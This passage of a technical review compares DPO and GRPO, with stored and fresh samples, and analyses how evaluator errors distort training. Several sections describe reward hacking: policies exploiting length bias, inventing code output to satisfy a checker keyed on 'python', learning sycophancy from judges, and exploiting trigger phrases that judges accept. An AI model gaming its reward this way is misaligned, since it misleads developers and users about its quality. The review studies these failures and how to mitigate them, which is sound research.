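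| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

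(The paper prints the headings of the two middle columns the other way round. This looks like a slip, since a later table in the same paper gives 32.0 and 62.8 as AlpacaEval results with GPT-4o as the judge.)

Online DPO uses the same loss as offline DPO but scores between 12 and 30 points higher, depending on the column. GRPO also uses fresh samples, but with a different loss. It scores 7.9 points lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but 3.9 points higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o, where the two 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Fresh samples therefore help on every measure, while the better loss depends on the benchmark and the judge. The comparison also covers only one version of each loss. The GRPO version did not divide by the standard deviation or the response length, and its β was a tenth of DPO's.

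Lanchantin and colleagues conclude that semi-online DPO performs about as well as online DPO. With s = 10, this is true in three of the four columns, where semi-online DPO comes within two points of online DPO. In the fourth, it closes less than half of the gap between offline and online training.

Repetition could exaggerate the harm from stored samples in this experiment, but it is unlikely to be the main cause. Each update used 32 prompts, so 1,500 updates pass through the 1,000 prompts 48 times, and the offline policy would see the same pairs each time. The same work includes a mathematics experiment with a much larger pool of 261,440 problems and an answer checker in place of the reward model. On the Math500 test, accuracy rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with offline DPO, 58.7% with online DPO and 58.1% with GRPO. Even with the larger pool, offline training achieved about half of the online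 gain, as it did on AlpacaEval with GPT-4-1106.

The mathematics experiment also tested whether using only two responses makes DPO much worse. Averaging the DPO loss over every pairing of a correct and an incorrect response made no substantial difference, and neither did adding GRPO's loss.

### Length, stability and mixed rewards

On WildChat prompts, responses generally grew longer during online and semi-online training because the policy learned to exploit the reward model's bias toward length. To account for this, Lanchantin and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest length-normalised reward on 470 held-out prompts. The same reward model was therefore used both to train the policies and to select the checkpoints, and length normalisation corrects for only one of its biases.

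In mathematics, by contrast, the policy's shorter answers were more often correct early in training. When the reference policy stayed fixed, online DPO could collapse into very short answers and lose accuracy. Updating the reference along with the policy that generates the samples kept training stable.

DPO runs also often diverged without warning. A larger epsilon, a constant in the Adam optimiser that damps updates when gradients are tiny, made this less common. With an interval of s = 100, training worked well in mathematics but was too unstable on WildChat. With only 1,000 prompts, 100 updates make about three passes through the same responses before new ones arrive.

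A further experiment combined the reward model with the answer checker. It used online DPO throughout, and GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Both in every batch | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
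| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Training against the reward model alone lowered mathematics results by 12.4 points, and doing so as the last stage erased everything the policy had gained from the answer checker. Mixing both kinds of reward in each batch avoided this loss. The mixed run also did better on chat than the chat-only run, but it had 50,000 WildChat prompts instead of 1,000, so the extra data may explain the gain. The policy that trained on chat first provides better evidence that training with the answer checker improves chat, because its chat results rose by 9 and 12 points during a second stage that contained only mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that this happened because the chat benchmarks include some mathematics and coding prompts.

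### Policies trained with Rubric-ARROW

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with DPO and GRPO, using Rubric-ARROW and several other evaluators. The next table gives the average of four scores on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval. RIFL is another rubric-based evaluator. Before training, the model scored 77.3 on IFEval and 36.2 on AlpacaEval.

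| Evaluator | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 76.0 | 77.9 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| RIFL | 79.4 | 78.6 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Rubric-ARROW, warm-up only | 78.0 | 79.0 | 42.1 | 44.9 |
| Rubric-ARROW | 80.7 | 80.7 | 45.7 | 49.3 |

With Skywork as the evaluator, DPO appears to make the policy worse at following instructions, and GRPO appears to make it slightly better. These results are weak evidence about the two algorithms, because Jiang and colleagues took the Skywork DPO results from another paper, and the two runs may differ in prompts, settings and even the version of the reward model.

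With the other three evaluators, GRPO scores 1.3 to 3.6 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval, and neither method is consistently better on IFEval. With the finished Rubric-ARROW, both methods get the same IFEval average. The DPO and GRPO runs differ in the loss, the age of the samples, and some other settings. For example, the DPO runs included an extra term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

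Jiang and colleagues also tried iterative DPO, which isolates part of the effect of fresh samples. With Rubric-ARROW, iterative DPO raised the average over four Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval scores from 50.7 to 53.0. Most of the improvement came from Arena-Hard. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score stayed almost the same, at 45.5, and the IFEval average fell slightly to 80.3. With three other rubric-based evaluators, the four-score average rose by 2.0 to 2.7 points.

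### A judge at the end as well as the start

Most of these differences appear on benchmarks where another language model judges which response is better. If that judge and the evaluator both favor certain features, such as confident wording or heavy formatting, a policy can gain on the benchmark by learning to produce them. Controlling for length removes the advantage of only one such feature. Online training may exploit shared preferences more than offline training does, because the policy keeps finding responses that score higher.

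Lanchantin and colleagues' results show how far a judge's judgments can differ from other measures. After chat training, their 8-billion-parameter policy had an AlpacaEval win rate of 62.8%, compared with 43.5% for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a much larger model from the same family. On Math500, however, the small policy solved 35.0% of the problems, while the large model solved 67.2%. The win rate is therefore a poor guide to overall ability. People may still prefer the small policy's chat responses, but a human comparison would be needed to find out.

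The advantage of fresh samples is better supported than GRPO's lead on AlpacaEval, because it also appears in mathematics, where neither training nor testing used a language-model judge.

### Why stored samples fall behind

One common explanation is coverage, meaning how much of what the policy might write appears in the training data. Likelihood displacement can make a bad response more likely, and stored pairs cannot correct this if they don't include that response. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) gives a simple example with a model whose output had to follow a strict format. With a small β, offline DPO often led to outputs in the wrong format. With GRPO, the model followed the format every time, even with β = 0, because any malformed response got a reward of −1 when the policy wrote it. The experiment changed both the loss and whether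 the samples were stored or fresh, but online DPO should have the same protection, since it would also train on the policy's own formatting errors.

Tang, Guo and colleagues found in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) that neither the coverage nor the quality of offline data convincingly explained the gap by itself. They also found that offline training made policies better at telling good responses from bad ones but worse at writing good ones, while online training did the reverse. This is consistent with the DPO loss, which can fall even when the policy's typical responses don't improve.

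*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) presents a theory in which coverage improves during training. Each round produces a better policy, whose samples make the next round's comparisons more informative about good responses. The paper also proves that, in a simplified setting, well-designed stored data can give near-optimal coverage in all later rounds of online training. Stored samples can therefore be a good starting point for online training even where they cannot replace it.

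Another explanation is that stored pairs become less useful as the policy changes. Suppose DPO has trained on the pair (A, H) from the invented example until the margin m reaches 4. The pair's weight has then fallen to 0.018, so it has almost no further effect. The policy may no longer produce anything like H, but it still has other faults, which only new samples would reveal.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) tested this with a model that predicts protein structures. Online and offline DPO used the same loss and the same number of scores. For one protein, the two performed about equally with 100 scores. With 1,000, the online version reached an average structural similarity of 0.708 (1 is a perfect match), while the offline version stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 regardless of the number of scores. Extra scores helped only when they were used on samples from the improved model.

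Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *HUMANLINE*, showed that GRPO also does worse with stored samples. They trained Llama3-8B-Instruct with offline and online versions of three losses, including DPO and GRPO, using the ArmoRM reward model and the same number of examples. The online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as the offline versions. However, the offline samples were not only old but also generated by other models.

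They then closed the gap without fresh samples by making two changes to the loss. They kept the reference policy one step behind the trained policy and clipped each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48. They explain the result with prospect theory, an account of how people misjudge probabilities, and argue that fresh samples come closer to what people think a model is likely to write. For DPO, a simpler explanation is that when the reference follows the policy, margins return to near zero and old pairs regain their weight. Consistent with this, most of the improvement came from moving the reference. The method still needed suitable data, and it did markedly worse on the quarter of responses that were least likely under the starting policy.

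In *How Much Online RL is Enough?*, Verma and Ravindran (2026) propose that the gap comes from how informative the pairs are. They trained a policy with a short GRPO warm-up, sampled eight answers per problem from it, and used them to train a fresh copy of the original model with offline DPO. On Math500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.4% with samples from a policy warmed up for 150 steps, compared with 56.2% with samples from the original model. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 150-step warm-up did not help. Its best score was 49.4%, after a 500-step warm-up, compared with 47.1% with samples from the original model.

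Staleness alone does not easily explain these results, because samples from a different policy worked better than the model's own. Verma and Ravindran argue that pairs are most useful when they come from problems that the policy solves about half the time. Their evidence is weak, since the share of such problems had a correlation of only 0.37 with final accuracy across six warm-up lengths. Their offline policies also beat full GRPO training, which reached 51.6% on Qwen2.5-7B, but that baseline used only two responses per problem and cut them off at 384 tokens, often before the answer. All the rewards came from an answer checker, so the method remains untested with a learned evaluator.

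The evaluator can also be the problem if it has to score responses unlike those it trained on. This cannot explain the whole offline gap, which also appears with an answer checker, but it does limit how much fresh samples can help. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used a fine-tuned 0.5-billion-parameter model to label fresh responses from a 3-billion-parameter policy. The policy did substantially worse than it did with a dedicated reward model of the same size. The fresh responses differed clearly from the chosen responses in the stored data, which may be why the labeller worked poorly.

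The policy also has to be good enough, since online training can only reinforce responses the policy generates. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), a variant of GRPO did slightly worse than the best offline methods on school mathematics with a 0.5-billion-parameter model. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was the best method, reaching 58.0% accuracy compared with 49.8% for offline DPO.

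The choice of reward can also change which method performs better. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compared GRPO with an offline version of DPO that builds its pairs from group-relative rewards. GRPO showed signs of instability when the reward combined several components. With a single reward for search results, GRPO raised that reward to 0.750, compared with 0.732 for DPO, but lost more on the other criteria. The final search rankings were almost equally good.

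### What fresh samples cost

In a single pass through the prompts, offline and online training need the same number of scores, one per response. When training returns to a prompt, offline training reuses the old scores, while online training needs new ones. With eight responses per prompt, a run like Lanchantin and colleagues' would need 8,000 scores offline and 384,000 online. A developer can also reuse stored scores in later runs, for example to try five values of β after scoring the responses once.

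Generating the responses often takes more compute than scoring them. In the *HUMANLINE* experiments, online GRPO took over 12 times as long as offline GRPO, while the modified offline version took about twice as long as offline GRPO. Verma and Ravindran used about 2.2 GPU-hours for offline DPO on Qwen2.5-7B, 3.8 with the short warm-up and 26.6 for full GRPO training, all without a learned evaluator.

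The share of hardware needed for generation depends partly on response length. Lanchantin and colleagues limited chat responses to 1,024 tokens and used 8 GPUs for inference and 32 for training. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes a GRPO run that had a 16,384-token limit and used 16 of its 24 GPUs for generation.

A judge that reasons before it scores adds a second round of generation. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a reasoning judge supplied the rewards for 90 steps of GRPO, with a batch size of 512 and eight responses per prompt. If the batch size counts prompts, the judge scored 368,640 responses. At 1,000 tokens of reasoning each, it would have generated about 370 million tokens. Building DPO pairs from the same number of responses would take as many tokens, but the judge could score them all before training, on whatever hardware was free, whereas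 a slow judge delays every update in online training.

Semi-online training removes some of this waiting. With s = 10, the policy can generate the responses for ten updates in parallel, and the evaluator can score them while training continues. DPO also needs less memory per prompt than GRPO, because each update trains on two responses instead of the whole group. But if prompts repeat, semi-online training still needs new scores on each pass, so it reduces training time more than it reduces the amount of scoring.

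### Recipes that use both

Developers can combine the two routes. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, examined ten technical reports on leading systems published between April 2025 and April 2026. It found that the systems had converged on using both DPO and GRPO in their final training stage, although the exact variants still differed.

The same combination appears in language models. *WildTrace* (2026), which studies how to detect a model's training data, builds on Olmo 3, a fully open family of models. Its 7-billion-parameter model goes through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then 450 steps of GRPO with eight responses per prompt.

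Running DPO first makes sense as a way to save compute. Training on stored pairs can improve the policy until its groups contain some good responses, and GRPO can then work on the remaining faults. The results for the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models fit this reasoning, since online training helped only the model that already solved enough problems. Verma and Ravindran's method reverses the order and uses GRPO to produce better pairs for DPO. A direct test of the two orders would have to give both the same evaluator and the same compute, and include runs that use all of that compute on DPO alone or GRPO alone.

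## How the evaluator's errors enter pairs and rewards

The same evaluator errors affect DPO and GRPO differently. In DPO, an error matters only if it changes which responses form the pair or which of the two scores higher. In GRPO, every error makes some advantage too high or too low, which changes the update a little. In both methods, the harm depends mainly on whether the errors follow a pattern that the policy can learn.

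### Random and systematic error

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, among responses of equal quality, it does not depend on the prompt or the response. A systematic error depends on a feature of either, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. A policy can learn to exploit only systematic errors, by producing the features they depend on.

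The score of 9 for response A in the invented example could come from either kind of error. A judge that samples its reasoning may have missed A's mistake on this run and might give A a 4 on another. Or the judge may overrate long, fluent answers, in which case the next answer like A will also score about 9. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, but it can make a third kind of error, where one particular wording distorts the score. This error acts like random error in training because the policy rarely writes the same long response twice, but scoring the response again does not reduce it.

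Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors by adding each to a correct checker. They trained two small models on sums of three to six decimal numbers. With moderate random errors, training took longer but reached about the same accuracy. When the checker instead accepted every response containing the word "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that final accuracy was then 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct checker, in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of such errors.

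Learned evaluators also have triggers that make them accept wrong responses. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which each wrong response was only a single symbol or a stock phrase for starting a line of reasoning. As judges, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

### Agreement, length and style

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, traced one systematic bias, sycophancy, from judge to policy. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a user whose claim calls for correction or qualification. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write two grading rubrics for each, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. The prompt for writing the rubrics never mentioned sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony still rewarded responses that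 "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

Llama 3.2 3B was then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps under each of the 40 rubrics, and once more under a neutral judge. A separate grader, which had a label for whether each user's claim was valid, measured how often the trained models agreed inappropriately. The rate averaged 39.9% with the emphasised values, 36.9% with their opposites and 37.9% with the neutral judge. For all 20 values, it was higher with the emphasised value than with its opposite. The average gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at step 1,000.

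The effect was consistent across 20 pairs, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it was modest, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had selected the values because they seemed likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows that a bias in a rubric can reach the policy, but it gives little evidence of how often ordinary rubrics contain one.

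Reward models can learn the same bias toward agreement from human labels. In one of the three preference datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right, so the labels were often sound. A reward model trained on them may still learn that agreement is good in general.

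In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested public reward models for a bias toward agreeing with the user. In each prompt, the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that did not. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

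Length and style can have a much larger effect when they make up the whole score. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes/no legal questions, using a hand-written score that counted citations, legal terms and words. Responses grew from an average of 107 words to 193, and most hit the length limit before reaching the required answer line. The share of responses with a usable answer fell from 90% to 11%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

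A learned evaluator is less crude, but the same kind of error can account for much of the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers trained a policy with GRPO against a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained policy's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared.

### How often DPO gets a pair backwards

For random error, the chance of a wrong label has a simple formula. Suppose each score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and one response is better than the other by Δ. The difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the worse response gets the higher score with probability

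P(reversal) = Φ( −Δ / (σ√2) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| True gap Δ | Chance of reversal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 σ | 36% |
| 1 σ | 24% |
| 2 σ | 8% |
| 3 σ | 2% |

Every pair starts with the same weight in DPO, so each reversed pair initially cancels one similar correct pair. If the evaluator reverses a share ε of similar pairs, the first DPO step has the right direction on average but only 1 − 2ε of its full strength, or 52% when ε is 24%.

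Reversed pairs gain influence as training continues. Once the policy has learned a margin of 2 in favour of the better kind of response, a reversed pair has 7.4 times the weight of a correctly labelled one. If a fraction ε of the pairs is reversed, the effects of reversed and correctly labelled pairs cancel out when the margin reaches log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 1.15 for ε = 24%. The policy can exceed this margin only by memorising individual pairs, as happens in the simplified setting that Fisch and colleagues analysed.

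Choosing pairs with wide score gaps makes random reversals much rarer. Suppose true quality and error are both normally distributed, with equal variance across responses. The evaluator then ranks the worse response higher in 25% of randomly chosen pairs. The highest and lowest of five scores are on average 2.3 standard deviations apart, and a pair with that gap has a 5% chance of being reversed. With 200 scores, the average gap is 5.5 standard deviations, and the chance at that gap is about 1 in 20,000. Random error of this kind therefore cannot explain why the usual pairing rule did worse with more samples in Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

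The scores of A and H are 3.6 standard deviations apart, so the same calculation gives about a 0.5% chance that their order is reversed. When a pair with such a wide gap is in the wrong order, systematic error is a more likely cause than random error.

The evaluator is also more accurate than this one pair suggests. Across the 25 untied pairs, it orders 68% correctly, and the response it prefers is on average 1.2 ranks better in true quality. DPO would therefore gain, on average, from a pair drawn at random. But the usual rule selects A and H, and the chosen response in that pair is two ranks worse than the rejected one.

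### How wrong verdicts change a GRPO update

With accept-or-reject scores, random error has two rates. Let f be the false-positive rate, the share of bad responses that the evaluator accepts, and g the false-negative rate, the share of good responses that it rejects. Write c = 1 for a good response and c = 0 for a bad one. The expected reward is

E[r] = f + (1 − f − g) · c

Suppose the evaluator gives a reward of 1 to responses it passes and 0 to those it fails. If it passes a fraction f = 0.2 of bad responses and fails a fraction g = 0.1 of good ones, a good response receives an average reward of 0.9 and a bad one 0.2. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes the constant offset f. The difference between good and bad is 0.7 instead of 1, so the average update keeps its direction but shrinks by 30%. If f + g = 1, the rewards contain no information about which responses are good. If the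 sum is greater than 1, the average update favors bad responses.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the update again. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the expected gap between the advantages of good and bad responses becomes (1 − f − g)/s, where s is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. The next table applies this formula to large groups.

| Good responses in the group | No errors | f = 0.3, g = 0 | f = 0, g = 0.3 |
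|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.45 | 2.74 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.47 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 2.74 | 1.45 |

False positives do more damage than false negatives on hard prompts, because many of the accepted responses are bad, while false negatives do more damage on easy prompts. This may help explain a result in *Rate or Fate?*, which Gupta and Joshi summarise. In its code-generation experiments, with 1 − f − g fixed at 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The policy scored only 20.8 without errors, which suggests that most of the problems were hard for it.

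The evaluator's errors shrink the reward signal but not the KL penalty, so longer training alone cannot make up for the smaller updates. If GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, its objective with error rates f and g is equivalent to one with no errors and a KL coefficient of β/(1 − f − g). Error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 therefore have the same effect as raising β by 43%, which keeps the final policy closer to the reference. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) also concludes that, with fixed regularisation, these errors make training settle on a weaker policy.

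In experiments, training sometimes tolerates many wrong rewards and sometimes fails unexpectedly. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning. The effect also depends on whether the errors affect whole groups or individual responses. In another experiment, flipping all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while flipping the rewards for 10% of individual responses lowered them by three to five.

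When the evaluator gives graded scores, an independent error with a mean of zero adds nothing to the update on average, but it increases the standard deviation by which GRPO divides. If the error has the same variance as true quality, the part of each advantage that reflects quality shrinks to about 71% of its original size.

### The luckiest of n responses

Picking the response with the highest score also tends to pick errors in its favour. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of a score's distance from the average is error, on average. The highest-scoring of five responses is expected to score 1.64 standard deviations of true quality above the average, but its true quality is only 0.82 above. With 100 responses, the figures are 3.55 and 1.77. True quality therefore still rises with the number of responses, but only half as much as the score.

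If the evaluator makes rare, very large errors, choosing from more responses can lead to a worse choice. Suppose scores are accurate except that one response in 100 gets 10 extra points regardless of its quality. The highest-scoring of ten responses is then 1.39 points better than average. With 100 responses, the gain falls to 1.09, because the highest-scoring response is usually one that got the extra points and may be of ordinary quality.

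Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They split the score into true quality and an independent error, and select responses that score above a threshold. If very large errors are rare enough, the average quality of the selected responses keeps rising with the threshold. If the error is heavy-tailed (extreme values are not very rare) and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, average quality falls back to its level before selection as the threshold rises.

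Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the reward models they tested. For example, when Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked approximately normal. This is only partly reassuring, because the theorem's good case also requires the error to be independent of quality, and they say this seems not to hold in practice.

A systematic error can reverse the trend even without a heavy tail. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write each of the eight invented responses, and the evaluator gives a response the same score every time. The table shows what happens when the evaluator picks the top-scoring response from n samples, breaking ties at random.

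| Samples n | Chance that A wins | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 4.50 |
| 2 | 23% | 4.97 |
| 3 | 33% | 5.02 |
| 4 | 41% | 4.85 |
| 8 | 66% | 3.84 |
| 16 | 88% | 2.65 |

With few samples, selection mostly filters out F, G and H. From four samples onwards, the growing chance of finding A outweighs that benefit. DPO's chosen responses are selected this way, so a developer who raises n to improve them may instead get more of the responses that the evaluator overrates most.

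Shapira and colleagues tested the corresponding prediction for sycophancy. They divided prompts by whether agreeing or correcting responses had the higher average reward. As n increased, the selected response agreed with the user more often on the first group and less often on the second. They had measured the rewards on responses from a different model, which makes the successful prediction more convincing.

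### Covariance as a test of one update

GRPO uses every response's score rather than picking a single winner, so whether its update improves true quality depends on all the scores together. The covariance between score and true quality combines them into one number. It is the average, over all responses, of the score's difference from its mean times the true quality's difference from its mean.

| Response | Score minus mean | True quality minus mean | Product |
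|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| B | +1 | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| C | +1 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| D | 0 | +1.5 | 0 |
| E | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| F | −1 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| G | −1 | −3.5 | +3.5 |
| H | −3 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

The products add up to 5, so the covariance is 5/8, or +0.625. The GRPO step improves average quality despite the error in A, because it also reinforces B and C and suppresses F and G. A DPO step on the pair (A, H) lowers average quality.

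The table also shows that a wrong score need not do harm. The evaluator ranks H last although three responses are worse, yet H's product is positive. H is slightly below average, so the policy improves by writing it less often. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove related results for a simplified policy. Errors on responses that score below the policy's average usually do little damage unless the response is one of the best. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also usually do little damage. Scoring a mediocre response too low can speed up learning if it keeps the policy from settling on that response.

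The covariance is exactly the right quantity for a tabular policy, which has a separate parameter for every response, when training follows the natural gradient. The natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, instead of by how much it changes the parameters. A small step of size η then multiplies each response's probability by 1 + η(r(y) − r̄), where r̄ is the policy's average score. Writing q(y) for true quality, the average quality changes by

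η Σ π(y) ( r(y) − r̄ ) q(y) = η · Cov(r, q)

to first order in η. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the step larger or smaller but doesn't change its sign for a single prompt. Shapira and colleagues derive the same result for the shared objective: with a large β, the change in any behaviour is approximately its covariance with the score, divided by β.

The result holds only for the current policy, because training changes the probabilities used in the average. If the policy comes to produce a second copy of A in place of D, the mean score rises to 6.375, the mean quality falls to 4, and the covariance becomes −0.125. Training on the same scores now lowers average quality. If the policy follows the shared objective's solution as β falls, the covariance turns negative when A's probability reaches about 20%. By then, average quality has risen only from 4.50 to 4.55.

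In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a similar quantity separated harmful triggers from milder ones. For each phrase, they averaged the advantages that the correct checker would have given the responses containing it. This average multiplied by the phrase's frequency is the covariance between the phrase and normalised correctness. Frequent phrases with a negative average led to collapse when a faulty checker rewarded them. Those with a positive average usually only stopped further improvement, as "Certainly" did.

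For real language models, the covariance is an approximation. Shang and colleagues show that the ordinary gradient weights each response's advantage by its probability one extra time, so common responses have more influence than the covariance gives them. Responses also share parameters, so reinforcing A can make other long, fluent answers more likely. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a guarantee rather than an estimate, based on the correlation between score and true reward under the starting policy. The guarantee is weak when this correlation is low, and the correlation for the eight responses is only 0.16.

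A developer can estimate the covariance by having people label a sample of the policy's current responses. This estimate is more informative about the next update than pairwise accuracy, which was 68% on untied pairs even though the evaluator was close to doing harm.

### Repeated judging and ensembles

Scoring each response several times and averaging the scores reduces errors that vary between runs. Averaging four runs halves σ, which lowers the chance of reversing a pair with a true gap of one original σ from 24% to 8%. A majority vote over five runs also helped in Jiang and colleagues' tests of Rubric-ARROW, but it took five times the compute. Scoring every response once and then rescoring only those selected for DPO pairs takes less compute. The second score has a new error, so it does not repeat the error that helped the response win.

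Repetition does nothing about a preference that the judge shows on every run. Different evaluators can help with that, provided they do not share the preference. If k evaluators have errors with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of κ between any two, the variance of their average error is

σ² · ( 1 + (k − 1) κ ) / k

With κ = 0.44, nine evaluators reduce the variance no more than two independent ones would. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding that nine leading language models used as judges were worth about two independent votes.

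Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can also be a sign of error. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues scored each response by the lowest score in the ensemble, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Both methods reduced reward hacking in best-of-n selection and in PPO, as measured by a larger reward model used as the gold standard. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors.

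Fisch and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their five reward models different length preferences, but this only addressed a bias they had thought of. More recent attempts to correct for judges' shared errors have had mixed results. According to Gupta and Joshi, one method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, while another study closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Neither study used its combined judge to train a policy.

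### Losses and rewards that allow for errors

If the evaluator reverses pairs at a known rate, DPO's loss can account for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary loss at margin m, where σ is again the logistic function, and replace it with

loss = [ (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random label reversals at rate ε, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on correct labels. It also reduces the relative weight of pairs that contradict the policy. With ε = 0.2, a pair at a margin of −2 has 2.7 times the weight of a pair at +2, compared with 7.4 times in ordinary DPO. In tests on film reviews and assistant dialogues, the method was more robust to noisy labels than ordinary DPO.

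Under the correction, a pair's weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or one third for ε = 0.2, so the loss keeps widening the margin even after the policy has learned the order. The correction also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be reversed, but random errors in scores reverse close pairs much more often than distant ones. An evaluator that systematically prefers long, fluent answers reverses pairs like (A, H) every time, and the corrected loss still raises A.

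GRPO needs a different correction, applied after it normalises the rewards. Subtracting f from each accept-or-reject reward and dividing by 1 − f − g has no effect, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) points out, because the subtraction and division in GRPO's normalisation cancel it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code from a correction after normalisation, using error rates measured on labelled examples. On those examples, one reward model accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

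These corrections also depend on the errors being random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with answer keys that contained the model's typical mistakes. A correction of the GRPO update failed in that experiment even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

A direct penalty is more promising for a systematic error that the developer can identify. Shapira and colleagues subtract an amount λ from the score of every response that agrees with a false claim, and derive the smallest λ that keeps training from increasing such agreement. The same formula works for any feature that a program or model can detect. Suppose a detector flags only A in the invented example with β = 2. A penalty of about 3.1 lowers A's score from 9 to 5.9 and keeps its probability at 12.5%, instead of letting it rise to 40%. Average true quality becomes 5.3 instead of 4.3. Shapira and colleagues did not train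 a policy with their penalty, and they warn that a policy might learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

### Errors that the scores cannot reveal

All these remedies need information beyond the evaluator's own scores, such as an error rate, a second evaluator or a suspected bias. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that some outside information is necessary. When an evaluator accepts every correct response and some wrong ones, the complete training record of every prompt, response, verdict and gradient looks the same as if every accepted response were correct, so no monitor can detect the errors from that record alone.

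Attempts to reduce the errors are limited for the same reason. Suppose the evaluator accepts both A and B, but one of them is wrong. An update that makes A less likely and B more likely helps if A is wrong and does harm if B is wrong, and nothing in the record shows which is the case. A KL penalty doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because it depends only on the policy and the reference model.

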